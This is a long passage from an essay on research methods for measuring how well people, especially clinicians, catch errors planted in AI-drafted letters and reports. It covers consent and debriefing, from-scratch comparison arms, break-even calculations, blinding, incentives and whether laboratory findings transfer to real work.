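Researchers can avoid mentioning the planted errors without saying anything false, for example by telling editors, "Please edit these letters as you would at work." Telling them "Our doctors have already checked these letters" would be false, and it would also give them a reason to stop checking. Studies of AI advice often mislead participants rather than just withhold information. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, for example, believed that the simulated suggestions came from a new AI product. In a blog post, Collins has some sympathy for simulating AI, because a working system is difficult to build, but complains that researchers often misrepresent the AI completely.

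True statements can also mislead participants. ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests is little guide to the quality of six recommendations when researchers have deliberately put errors in three of them. Similarly, in an editing study, a researcher who plants errors in 20% of letters shouldn't quote the original system's 2% error rate as if it applied to those letters. "An AI system wrote these letters" is also not quite true once someone has changed the dose. "These letters are based on drafts by an AI system" is accurate and unlikely to affect how anyone edits.

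The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible. That is a reason to try full disclosure or a general warning first, and to withhold information only if disclosing it changes the results. In that case, participants can still consent to not knowing everything. The form might read: "We can't explain the whole purpose of this study in advance, because that could affect how you edit. We will explain it at the end, and you can then withdraw your data." This wording will make some people suspicious, so every group should get the same form.

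An employer that plants errors in drafts that staff edit as part of their real work could ease the problem of consent by telling them that some drafts this year will contain test errors, without saying which ones or when. The warning might make staff edit more carefully all year, however.

#### Debriefing

After the session, the researcher should tell participants that the draft contained planted errors and explain why nobody warned them. Under the ethics code, this should preferably happen as soon as each person finishes, but researchers may wait until they have collected all the data. Waiting makes sense when participants work together. In a study of nurses on the same ward, for example, the first to finish could tell the others about a wrong dose planted in the draft.

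Waiting to correct the planted errors leaves participants with false information for longer. A wrong appointment for an invented patient does no harm outside the study, but an outdated vaccination schedule could harm a real patient if a nurse remembers it and gives the advice the next day. The researcher needs to correct errors like that immediately or plant errors only in facts about the invented patients.

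The debriefing should show each wrong passage next to the correct wording, because people who missed an error won't know which facts to discard if they are told only that "some letters contained errors." It should include errors the participant seemed to catch, since some people delete a sentence without learning what was wrong with it. False information can keep influencing people even after a correction, so I would end with a short quiz on anything that matters clinically and go over any wrong answers.

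People may also be embarrassed to learn that they sent a patient ten times the right dose, even if the patient was imaginary. Telling them how many others missed the same error helps, as does promising in the consent form that their employer will never see individual results.

### When participants guess

Some participants in the no-warning group will work out what the study is about, and they may do so before the first letter. The public registration of Qazi and colleagues' first trial mentioned "deliberately flawed diagnostic information" weeks before the trial began, although the number of flawed cases was in a field marked as hidden. A physician who looked it up could have learned to expect errors. To avoid this, researchers can often register a study privately and publish the registration afterwards.

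The first planted error can reveal to editors that they are being tested. An editor who finds "50 mg" where the notes have "5 mg" may suspect a test and check every later letter more closely. The unwarned group then gradually comes to expect errors, as a warned group would. Researchers can measure this effect by varying which error comes first and comparing how often editors miss the same error when it comes first and when it comes later. Whether each editor catches the first error is the cleanest measure of ordinary vigilance, but using only first errors discards much of the data.

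At the end, before the debriefing, the researcher should ask what participants suspected. The questions should start broad and become more specific, so that the early ones don't suggest an answer:

1. What do you think this study was about?
2. Did anything about the letters seem unusual?
3. Did you think that anyone had put mistakes in them on purpose?
4. If so, when did you first think that, and what made you think it?

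If the third question came first, too many people would be classed as guessers, because some will say they knew all along. The last question helps identify these people, since a person who really suspected something can usually point to a letter. Someone who hasn't seen the editing scores should sort the answers, using rules written before the study.

Dropping everyone who guessed that they were being tested can bias the result, because careful editors find more errors and so have more reason to suspect a test. Suppose that 30 of 100 editors guessed, and that they retained 20% of the errors while the other 70 retained 55%. The share of errors retained is 44.5% with everyone included and 55% without those who guessed.

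The right figure for ordinary vigilance is 44.5% if the 30 were better editors who guessed because they found the errors, and 55% if they edited better only because they had guessed. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, so a study should report both numbers. If they are far apart, the study hasn't measured unwarned editing very precisely, however many people took part.

### A design that would decide

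The studies above leave open whether a warning changes how well people edit, because none of them compared different warnings while people edited documents with and without errors. A fairly simple study could test this. The researcher randomly assigns editors to no warning, a general warning or full disclosure, and gives each of them ten letters with the notes. Two of the letters contain one planted error each. The first three letters are always clean, so the researcher can see how the warning affects editing before anyone has found an error. The errors come from a large bank, and each one appears equally often in every group.

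With about 136 editors in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between retention rates of 60% and 45% in any one of the three comparisons. This assumes the same within-person correlation of 0.2 as before and corrects for the higher risk of a false positive when making three comparisons. The study would need 408 editors and 4,080 reviews in total. At three minutes a letter, each editor would spend about half an hour.

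If full disclosure greatly reduced the retention rate and editors changed no more of the clean letters, editors could evidently find many errors they ordinarily miss. A study with full disclosure would then make everyday editing look much safer than it is. Researchers who want to know what happens at work would have to keep the planted errors secret and show whatever notice the real product carries. If the general warning made no difference, they could include it or leave it out.

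Full disclosure might instead lower the retention rate but also lead editors to change many more correct facts in the clean letters, with their sensitivity staying about the same. It would then measure what people do when they are more suspicious, not the best they can do. Secrecy would still affect the retention rate, but an employer would have little reason to expect stronger warnings to improve the letters.

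If all three groups did about equally well on both kinds of letter, researchers could disclose the errors from the start and avoid the ethical problems. Showing that the groups did about equally well would require about 460 editors in each group, as it would for prevalence.

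## Building a fair from-scratch comparison

Comparing warned editors with unwarned ones can show which instructions help, but a study needs a from-scratch arm to test whether people should start from an AI draft at all. People in that arm have no draft, and therefore no planted errors to retain, so a retention rate would be meaningless for them.

Both groups produce a final text, so the fair measure is the total number of errors in it. These include the writer's own errors in an unaided letter, and the planted and natural errors the editor left in, plus any the editor added, in an edited one. Auditors have to find them by checking each letter against the notes, without knowing which group wrote it.

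Auditors should work without the list of planted errors, because no such list exists for the unaided letters. If they had the list and overlooked 30% of unlisted errors, they would count every planted error left in the edited drafts but only 70% of the errors in the unaided letters. The researcher can use the list afterwards to see how many of the remaining planted errors the auditors missed.

### How planting can decide the result

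Suppose people who write letters straight from the notes make an average of 0.8 errors per letter. Editors retain half of the errors in their draft and add 0.2 new ones:

errors after editing = 0.5 × errors in the draft + 0.2

| Errors in the draft | After editing | Unaided writing | Fewer errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (planted) | 1.7 | 0.8 | Unaided writing |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Neither |
| 0.5 (natural) | 0.45 | 0.8 | Editing |

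The editors are equally careful in every row. A researcher who plants three errors per draft will find that AI drafts make letters worse, even if the drafts people get at work average 0.5 errors each and make letters better.

It is more useful to report the break-even point, which is the number of errors per draft at which editing and unaided writing come out equal:

break-even = (unaided errors − new errors) / retention rate = (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 1.2

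An employer can compare this break-even point with the number of errors in its own drafts, but the break-even point needs a margin of error. If the unaided figure could be from 0.6 to 1.0, the break-even point could be from 0.8 to 1.6.

The formula also assumes that the retention rate stays the same however many errors a draft contains. If editors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, the break-even point will be lower. At one error per draft, the formula predicts 0.7 errors after editing, which is fewer than in unaided writing. But if editors retained 80% of the errors at that level, their letters would have 1.0 errors.

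Some results hold at any retention rate. If a draft has 0.5 errors, an editor who corrects none and adds 0.2 still finishes with 0.7, fewer than the unaided writer. Here, the retention rate affects whether the editor finishes with fewer errors only if the draft has more than 0.6.

The direct solution is to add an arm in which participants edit AI drafts exactly as the system wrote them. This arm needs many more drafts if natural errors are rare, and they can be very rare. The model that wrote the briefs for Lijo's experiment made no natural errors in 140 of them. The task was simple, with nine figures to look up, but an employer would have learned nothing about whether to use that model from a test that planted three errors in each brief.

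The same auditors should count the errors in the raw drafts and in the unaided letters. A strict auditor might find twice as many errors as a lenient one, so a break-even point from one audit can't be compared with an error count from another.

### What each arm isolates

Editors with a flawed AI draft might do worse than unaided writers because of the planted errors, but there are other possible reasons. Further arms can separate them:

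| Comparison for the flawed AI draft | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| The same draft without the planted errors | The effect of the planted errors |
| The same flawed draft, labelled as a colleague's | The effect of believing that an AI wrote it |
| A standard template | The effect of AI-written content instead of ready-made wording |
| Unaided writing | The overall effect of starting from this draft |
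| Unaided writing followed by a review | The effect of the draft when both groups check a finished text |

People who edit an error-free draft can only add errors, so comparing their letters with those of unaided writers shows the most that a perfect AI system could improve the letters. Qazi and colleagues' first trial had a control group that received error-free ChatGPT output, but no group that worked without ChatGPT.

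The review matters because editing involves reading a finished letter critically, which an unaided writer may never do. If a colleague's review removed half of the 0.8 errors in the unaided letters and added 0.05, those letters would have 0.45 errors, the same as letters edited from ordinary AI drafts. The drafts might still save time, but they wouldn't make the letters more accurate.

#### Changing the label

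*Accepted with Minor Revisions* comes closest to testing the effect of the label. Its 297 participants, recruited for their computer science background, each edited three abstracts. Some got the published abstracts and others got AI-written versions. About half of each group learned where the abstracts came from.

People who were told that a human had written the abstract changed about 248 characters, compared with 310 for people who were told nothing. For the AI-written abstracts, the number fell from 245 to 211 with disclosure, a difference that could be due to chance. So calling a draft a colleague's work may make people edit it less.

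The labels were always true, so nobody saw the same abstract with the opposite label. Showing it under both labels would require lying to one group. Having a colleague write some of the drafts would avoid the lie, but those drafts would differ in style as well as in label.

The study measured edits and reviewers' opinions, not errors. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one on a scale where 50 meant equally good, and the researchers counted only scores above 50 as acceptances. If someone left a published abstract untouched, reviewers would have compared two identical texts, and the correct score of 50 would have counted as a rejection. An audit of errors doesn't penalise people for leaving a good text alone.

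### A template is also a draft

In their December 2024 pilot, Acosta and colleagues compared AI drafts with a template that describes a normal chest scan, using lines such as "No pleural effusion". A radiologist who forgets to change that line for a patient with fluid around the lungs has retained an error that nobody planted. Both groups were therefore editing text that could be wrong. The comparison makes sense for a hospital that already uses templates, but it doesn't show how radiologists would do with a blank page.

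The AI drafts also had advantages that a real system might not provide. GPT-4 wrote them from the findings in the scans' original reports, so they matched another radiologist's reading except for the planted errors. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the AI drafts, right or wrong, which could help a reader notice an invented finding but not a missing one.

The study found no significant difference in errors, but this is weak evidence that there is none. Multiplying the average errors per report by the number of reports gives about 8 errors in 30 reports with AI drafts and 11 in 29 reports with the template. Even if every report were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.45 fewer errors per report with the AI draft to 0.23 more, so the data are compatible with AI drafts increasing errors by 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the observed size,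 the study would have needed about 570 reports in each group.

The reports weren't independent either, because only three readers produced them. One reader's habits could have shifted the result considerably. Only about half of the AI drafts contained planted errors, so the comparison between flawed drafts and the template used even fewer reports. A single radiologist counted the errors, and Acosta and colleagues don't say whether the radiologist knew which reports had started as AI drafts.

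They conclude that AI drafts can speed up reporting "while maintaining diagnostic accuracy". The study supports the claim about speed better than the claim about accuracy, since failing to find a difference in accuracy isn't evidence that there is none.

### Keeping the conditions equal

All participants should have the same sources, and the AI system should have no others. In the study of audio descriptions, Do and colleagues found that one draft's mention of "chili sauce" came from the video's YouTube description. The AI system had received that text, but the editing page didn't show it, so editors couldn't check the claim on that page. Nurses would have the same problem if an AI system drafted letters from a patient's whole record but they saw only the notes from one visit.

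Giving editors and unaided writers the same time limit can favour the editors. In Do and colleagues' study, participants took an average of 38 minutes from scratch for the easy videos, 30 minutes with a draft from a bare prompt and 14 minutes with a draft from the guideline-based system. A 20-minute limit would have cut off many of the unaided writers. Researchers can set no limit and record how long each person takes, or use the limit that the real job imposes.

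Unaided writers can also have too much time. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto et al., 2026) compared AI drafts with unaided replies to patients, some sent by clinicians during ordinary work and others written by paid experts without the usual time pressure. The experts' replies are a good standard for judging drafts, but a hospital deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know how the drafts compare with the replies its clinicians send now.

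Pay can also distort the comparison. A flat fee per letter rewards an editor who accepts the draft immediately, whereas an unaided writer has to write something to get paid. A bonus for accuracy would give both groups a reason to check their work. In the abstract-editing study, participants got $15 for taking part and another $15 if reviewers accepted a randomly chosen one of their abstracts.

Both groups should have the same search engine, clinical guidance and spellchecker, but the unaided writers must not use AI, which is difficult to enforce. During pilots of the abstract-editing study, participants copied the abstracts and edited them elsewhere, so the researchers disabled copying and pasting. That wouldn't stop someone from retyping an answer from a phone. If a quarter of the unaided letter writers secretly used ordinary AI drafts, their group's average would fall from 0.8 errors to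 about 0.71, and the drafts would look less helpful than they are.

### Nine ophthalmologists and the problem of length

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies in which doctors both wrote from scratch and edited AI drafts. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft directly, and a third told the AI system what to change. Two other doctors then rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of harm, without being told how it had been written.

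Edited answers of both kinds scored significantly better than answers written from scratch on all three measures. Harmful ratings were rare, with 14 for answers written from scratch, 7 for those edited directly and 5 for those edited by instruction.

The AI drafts may well have helped, but the answers also differed greatly in length, averaging 90 characters when unaided and 335 when directly edited. One answer that raters considered inaccurate and potentially harmful read, in full, "Complete bed rest is not recommended. You can resume your daily activities." It left out every precaution a patient should take after surgery. The doctor surely knew some, but may not have wanted to type them. Three of the nine doctors also did one session on their phones, despite instructions to use a computer, and typing on a phone hinders writing from scratch more than editing.

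The difference in length weakens the blinding too. A rater who sees one short answer and two long ones can probably guess which doctor had no draft.

Counting errors per letter favours short letters that leave things out, and dividing by word count instead favours long letters padded with harmless sentences. An equal word limit is one solution, but it changes how people write. It is probably better to list the facts every letter must contain and score each as correct, wrong or missing. Auditors can then count any other false statements separately.

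The study contained no planted errors, and doctors changed only 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One doctor would have advised waiting two weeks before hair washing, but he left the draft's advice of one week because it was "not completely wrong". The AI draft therefore changed the patient's advice, but an auditor who accepts either answer would record no error. Researchers who care about such changes need to compare what the two groups recommend, as well as how many mistakes they make.

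### What unaided writers include

A from-scratch arm can reveal omissions that nobody planted. Each of Do and colleagues' participants described one video from scratch and edited drafts for four others. Both AI drafts for a fritter recipe left out an on-screen instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder:

| Starting point | Included the baking powder |
|---|---|
| From scratch | 14 of 16 |
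| Draft from the guideline-based system | 5 of 8 |
| Draft from a bare prompt | 1 of 6 |

Without the 16 people who started from scratch, it would have been reasonable to think the instruction was hard to notice. Their success suggests the drafts drew editors' attention away from it. But this is only one omission, and the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

Do and colleagues limited the from-scratch arm to two cooking videos because harder ones would have made the sessions too long. Their study therefore doesn't show whether unaided beginners would have correctly described the 90-degree turn in the origami video, which 12 of 13 editors left as 45 degrees. A from-scratch arm is most useful for difficult material like this, where editors miss subtle errors.

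Comparing AI drafts with clinicians' unaided replies to patients reveals a similar kind of omission. In Seegmiller and colleagues' data, 36% of clinicians' replies included questions about symptoms, compared with 2% of AI drafts written without special instructions. In an example from Dartmouth's account of the study, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, but the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft might contain no false statements, so a search for wrong facts could miss the missing question.

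### Estimating edits without editors

Seegmiller and colleagues tried to estimate how much work AI drafts would save, but no clinician in their study edited one. Instead, software compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written independently. Anything in the reply but not the draft counted as an expected addition, and anything in the draft but not the reply counted as an expected deletion. The final score combines the two:

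score = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of the draft that could stay, and R is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already covered. The best AI systems scored about 0.25 or 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 25–26% reduction in editing.

They also used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, and it scored only 0.24, hardly better than an AI draft. The score is probably this low because the measure counts every difference in judgment or preference as something the clinician would change, rather than because a good reply from a colleague would save so little work. Of the drafts they could edit directly, the ophthalmologists left 76% unchanged, including some with advice they would have given differently.

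Dartmouth's article says physicians may spend more time editing AI replies than they would writing their own. That could be true, but the study didn't measure time, as Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) points out. Dartmouth says the researchers plan to measure it in future work.

The study's size doesn't solve this problem. About 144,000 of its 146,000 conversations were training data, and the three sets used to evaluate drafts contained 700 examples in all. Comparing texts on this scale is a good way to find what AI drafts leave out or include unnecessarily, but it can't show which errors clinicians would correct.

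### Order and carry-over

In a crossover design, each person works both with and without a draft. This requires fewer people, because a careless writer affects both sides of the comparison. The studies of radiologists, ophthalmologists and novice describers all used a version of this design. None gave anyone the same case twice, so participants couldn't rely on remembering their earlier answer.

People can still learn from the drafts in other ways. Someone who has edited ten AI letters may copy their structure or remember to include a warning. One ophthalmologist said of the AI answers, "It changes our mindset." If so, an answer he wrote from scratch afterwards was not entirely unaided. Finding a planted error could also make people check their own writing more carefully.

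Randomising the order deals with fatigue and practice if they affect both conditions equally. It doesn't remove an effect that carries over mainly from one condition to the other. Suppose unaided writers make 0.8 errors per letter if they write first, but 0.6 if they have already edited AI drafts, while editors finish with 0.45 in either order. With half the participants in each order, the average advantage of editing is 0.25 errors per letter, although the advantage over unaided writers who have never seen the drafts is 0.35.

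Researchers should therefore report the first half of the session separately, since nothing can have carried over yet. They need enough people for that half to be informative by itself. Acosta and colleagues had only three readers, which was too few for this and meant they couldn't divide them equally between the two orders. If a large carry-over effect seems likely, it is safer to put editors and unaided writers in separate groups from the start.

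### Hiding the arm from auditors

Auditors may recognise an AI draft by its style even after someone has edited it. They might then check it more suspiciously, or trust it because it reads well. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* cites an experiment by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. Auditors who guess the source might show the same bias.

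Removing names and formatting helps a little. A more thorough method is to have one person copy the factual claims from each letter onto a standard form and another check the form against the notes. The second person sees "dose: 50 mg" without the sentence around it. The first person might make copying mistakes, so someone needs to check a sample of the forms. Raters still need to read the whole letter to find errors of tone and confusing explanations.

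At the end, auditors should guess which group produced each letter. If the two groups are the same size and the auditors are right much more than half the time, the researcher should report this and check whether the result depends on the letters the auditors recognised.

Even auditors who can't tell the groups apart may miss more errors in smoother text. To correct for this, the researcher can plant known errors in copies of both groups' letters after participants finish, then measure what share the auditors find in each group. Suppose both groups average 0.8 errors per letter, but auditors find 80% of errors in the unaided letters and 60% in the edited ones. They will report 0.64 errors per unaided letter and 0.48 per edited letter, so editing will seem better. Dividing each figure by its group's detection rate gives 0.8 for both, provided that the planted errors are as easy to find as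 the others.

Experimenters can also use the known errors to set auditors' pay. Reviewers in the abstract-editing study could earn a bonus if their score was close to the median of three reviewers' scores. This discourages random answers, but it also rewards people for guessing what others will say. Experimenters could instead pay auditors for each known error they find and deduct money for false alarms.

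### Time saved and defects let through

Even if edited letters contain more errors, an employer might accept them because they take less time. Lijo's break-even defect cost, which was 600 minutes in the earlier example, weighs the minutes saved against the excess escaped defects (the extra share of documents with a defect when people use AI). Lijo also reports the time saved as a share of the unaided time:

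time saved = 1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI)

The tool in that example saves 18 minutes per task, so if the task takes 90 minutes unaided, the time saved is 20%.

A tool that saves time without adding defects needs no break-even figure, because it is at least as good on both measures. If a tool is slower but prevents defects, it is worthwhile only when a defect costs more than the break-even figure.

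Lijo applies the method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 would handle it badly. Without AI, consultants took an average of 37.7 minutes and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. The break-even point is 11.5 / 0.245, or about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. But this figure depends on the task chosen, just as the result of an editing study can depend on how many errors the researcher plants.

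In the letter example, if errors occur independently, about 55% of unaided letters contain at least one. After editing, the share is 82% with three planted errors per draft and 36% with ordinary drafts. If the drafts save 18 minutes in both cases, the break-even point in the study with planted errors would be 18 / 0.27, or about 67 minutes lost per defective letter. With ordinary drafts, editing would be both faster and more accurate, so there would be no trade-off. Drafts with more errors probably also take longer to correct, which is another reason to measure time on ordinary drafts.

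The ophthalmology study shows why time needs to be reported alongside errors. Doctors took 28 seconds per answer when they edited directly and 52 seconds when they wrote from scratch. But the answers they changed took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing a new one. Nearly all of the saving came from the 110 answers they left alone, which took about 21 seconds each. If any of those were wrong, part of the burden has passed from the doctors to the patient, or to whoever else has to deal with the consequences.

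The choice of average matters as well. Lijo reanalysed a study of experienced programmers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Across the same 246 tasks, early-2025 AI tools made work 19% slower if each task's proportional change counts equally, or 24% slower if the measure is total hours. An employer usually cares about total hours. Researchers should choose which average to use before they see the data.

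### When editors are enough

A from-scratch arm adds participants, long writing sessions and an audit. Some researchers leave it out when they only want to know which way of reviewing a draft works better, as Ghosh and colleagues did in deciding against a manual condition. This is reasonable because if one group edits with a checklist and another edits the same drafts without it, the error rate for unaided writing doesn't affect the difference between them. The list of planted errors is enough to compare the groups' retention rates, although researchers still need to check for new errors.

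The result can't support a broader claim that the drafts are safe to use. For drafts with three planted errors, a checklist that reduced the retention rate from 50% to 40% would cut the errors per finished letter from 1.7 to 1.4, but unaided writers would still do better, with 0.8. The checklist would also raise the break-even point from 1.2 errors per draft to 1.5, which the researcher couldn't calculate without the unaided error rate. If the checklist took more time than the draft saved, an employer might prefer to have people write the letters from scratch.

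An employer needs the from-scratch arm only if it is still deciding whether to use AI drafts. Even then, researchers may be able to measure unaided writing once and reuse the result when they test new checklists or warnings, as long as the staff, the letters and the auditors' standards stay much the same.

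## Whether laboratory results predict errors in real work

An employer that relies on a laboratory result assumes that its staff edit at work roughly as people did in the study. Suppose three nurses leave in 20%, 30% and 40% of the errors in a laboratory, and 40%, 60% and 80% of the errors in letters to real patients. The laboratory rates are half the rates at work, but they put the nurses in the right order. If the nurses instead left in 40%, 30% and 20% of the errors at work, the laboratory average would be right but the order would be reversed.

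The employer needs to know the rate at which editors miss errors to estimate how many errors reach patients. A ranking of editors or kinds of error is enough to decide whom to train or which kind needs a second check.

### Reasons to expect a gap

| In the laboratory | Likely effect on the retention rate |
|---|---|
| People know that someone is studying them | Too low, because they take more care |
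| Errors are frequent | Too low, because people come to expect them |
| Sessions are short | Too low, because people haven't had time to tire |
| A missed error harms nobody | Too high, because there is less reason to check |
| The patient is a stranger | Too high, because nobody remembers the right dose |
| The record is thin | Too high, because there is less to check the draft against |
| No colleague reads the letter afterwards | Too high, as an estimate of what reaches the patient |

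Nobody has measured all of these effects for people editing AI drafts, so we cannot add them up. The best direct evidence comes from breast screening, where researchers have compared readings of the same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory. Reading mammograms is very different from editing letters, but in both jobs professionals look for something that is usually absent.

### The same mammograms in both settings

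In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Fifty of them showed cancer, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last insertion, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer.

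The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the normal mammograms in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but rarity alone can produce a gap of about this size. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked for guns and knives in X-rays of luggage, with equally low stakes throughout. They missed about 20% of the weapons when half of the bags contained one and about 40% when 2% did.

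Rarity may not be the whole explanation. Signal detection formulas give the radiologists a stricter criterion in the clinic (0.16, against −0.28 in the laboratory), as expected. But they also give a lower sensitivity (1.37 against 1.79), which a shift in criterion can't explain. With only 50 cancers and different groups of readers, the difference in sensitivity could easily be noise.

An earlier study, *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) by David Gur and colleagues, found the opposite. In a laboratory experiment, nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and their results there had varied less from one radiologist to another. The laboratory results alone would have understated their accuracy in the clinic and exaggerated the differences between them.

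Missing information in the laboratory may explain why readers in some studies did better in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, point out that clinic readers in earlier studies sometimes had computer aids or extra images that the laboratory lacked. They gave ten Australian readers the same kinds of information in both settings, except in one condition, where they withheld earlier mammograms. The readers' median accuracy was higher in the laboratory tests than in the clinic, possibly because they found more cancers.

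That improvement is hard to interpret. For each reader, Soh and colleagues aimed to include ten cancers the reader had found in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, so most readers' clinic scores were about 50% by design. Some of those misses were presumably bad luck, so scores would probably have risen on any second reading, even one in the clinic.

In the study, readers' decisions agreed with their clinic reports about equally well whether they took the test at their own workstation (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement) or in a laboratory (0.73). Agreement was slightly lower, at 0.69, for a different group of readers who were not given the patients' earlier mammograms. *Radiologist Self-training* also found no significant difference between test sets that Australian radiologists read at workshops and those read at work. These results suggest that, in an editing study, providing the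 full patient record matters more than a realistic room.

A larger study found little difference in misses. Miglioretti, Ichikawa and colleagues (2017), in *Correlation Between Screening Mammography Interpretive Performance on a Test Set*, gave test sets to 83 American radiologists. Depending on the set, they found 72% to 83% of the cancers, compared with 73% to 83% when radiologists had read the same mammograms in practice. (Most of the readings in practice were by other radiologists.)

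The radiologists' average sensitivity was 87% across all their own work and 69% on the tests. The tests used different cases and a different standard, since the 69% measures agreement with experts about which women needed further examination. The gap therefore doesn't show that the laboratory made radiologists much worse. For a valid comparison, a study of letters has to plant the same errors in the laboratory and in real work.

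### Raising the stakes

People in an editing study know that no patient will take the wrong dose. Researchers can't ethically change that, so most vary the pay.

Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people difficult mazes along with an AI system's answer to each. Each person solved some mazes for a bonus of one cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. People followed the AI's wrong answers less often when the bonus was higher.

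Later results are less encouraging. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters could earn a bonus for accuracy. Without AI help, they were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without it. When an AI system supplied search results and evidence, they were right 72.4% of the time with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Neither difference was significant, and the bonus did not significantly reduce reliance on wrong AI output.

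Higher stakes may even make matters worse. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2025) asked 52 online workers to diagnose an invented bone disease from pictures of virtual creatures, with an AI system that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. One group heard that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other heard that it was life-threatening and that they would start to lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90%.

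The high-stakes group took longer over each case but misdiagnosed more cases when the AI was wrong. In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI contradicted it. In the high-stakes group, taking longer had almost no such benefit. Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgment may have deferred to the AI under pressure.

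This could explain why the maze experiment came out differently, because anyone can check a route by tracing it. If so, real stakes should help an editor most with errors that can be checked against the notes, such as a wrong dose. They may help less when the editor has to judge whether a warning is needed. That is a guess, since none of these experiments involved editing a document.

Extra pay can also reward the wrong behaviour. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), participants could earn bonuses for solving tasks themselves. Where people were better at the task, the bonuses reduced reliance on the AI from 22% to 15% or 13%, depending on the bonus. But where the AI was better, a flat bonus cut reliance from 73% to 30%. Some participants agreed with the AI but solved the task themselves to get the money. An editing study that pays for each correction would probably produce many needless changes,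 so paying for the accuracy of the finished letter is safer.

People with something to lose may also decline to answer. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), monetary stakes made people more likely to say they didn't know and less likely to ask for AI advice. A nurse who is unsure about a dose can ring the doctor, but laboratory studies rarely offer this option, so they may count an error as retained when the nurse would have asked about it at work.

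#### How far a bonus resembles liability

Participants lose a small bonus whenever the researcher finds a mistake. Professionals can face ruinous liability, but only if somebody discovers the error and traces it to them. If one missed error in 500 leads to a complaint that takes a nurse 100 hours to deal with, the nurse loses an average of only 12 minutes per missed error.

If we put those 12 minutes into Lijo's model, with five minutes to find an error and ten to repair it, the model predicts that a nurse who cared only about time would never check a letter. Most nurses also care about the patient, and a bonus can't reproduce that. So these experiments can show that incentives sometimes affect checking, but we can't infer much from the size of that effect about how real responsibility affects checking.

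### Long shifts and long months

A short editing session could end before people become careless. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reported that people who watched a moving pointer for two hours missed more of its occasional double jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this kind of decline the vigilance decrement. The complacency in the flight simulator experiments took about 20 minutes to appear.

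An editor whose attention drifts can reread a sentence, whereas someone watching Mackworth's pointer could not go back to a movement they had missed. It is therefore risky to assume that Mackworth's effect would be the same size in editing, although a tired editor may be less willing to reread.

Evidence from skilled work is mixed at best. In a British trial that Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published in 2016, two readers checked each mammogram from more than a million women. For half of the batches, the second reader read them in the opposite order, so that the two readers wouldn't reach the same cases when they were most tired. Reversing the order did not significantly increase the number of cancers they found. Evans and colleagues' laboratory session lasted about three hours, yet the radiologists missed fewer cancers than they had in the clinic.

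Neither result rules out fatigue at the end of a night shift, or a slow decline over months as people get used to drafts that are nearly always right. Researchers can test for both in live work by planting comparable errors early and late in a shift, and in the first and sixth months. They should rotate the errors so that the late ones aren't harder.

Edit rates are a poor substitute for this test. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes a pilot at UC Davis Health, recommends watching for changes in how much physicians edit as a sign that they are becoming less vigilant, but physicians would also edit less if the AI system improved.

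### Knowing the patient and relying on colleagues

People who read a stranger's notes in a laboratory can't use their memory of the patient to catch errors in a draft. A nurse who spoke to the patient that morning may remember that the dose was 5 mg without opening the notes. Memory is especially useful for catching omissions, since the nurse can recall giving a warning that the draft leaves out. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians reviewed drafts about their own patients, typically about four hours after the visit.

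Familiarity could also make errors harder to notice, because people who already know what a letter should say may read what they expect to see. No study described here compares the same person editing letters about familiar and unfamiliar patients, so the net effect is unknown.

In real work, a colleague may also catch errors that the first reader missed. In the Australian screening service that Soh and colleagues studied, a second person independently reads every mammogram and can find a cancer that the first reader missed. A letter to a patient often has no second reader. If it has one who removes half of the remaining errors, a retention rate of 45% after the first reader means that 22.5% of the original errors reach the patient.

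In real work, the first editor may relax because someone else will check the draft. Suppose this raises the share of errors the first editor leaves in from the laboratory figure of 45% to 60%, and the second check catches half of those. Then 30% of the errors reach the patient. The laboratory figure would be too high as an estimate of the errors that reach the patient and too low as an estimate of those the first editor leaves in. A study should therefore record the remaining errors after each check.

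### Who misses most, and what they miss

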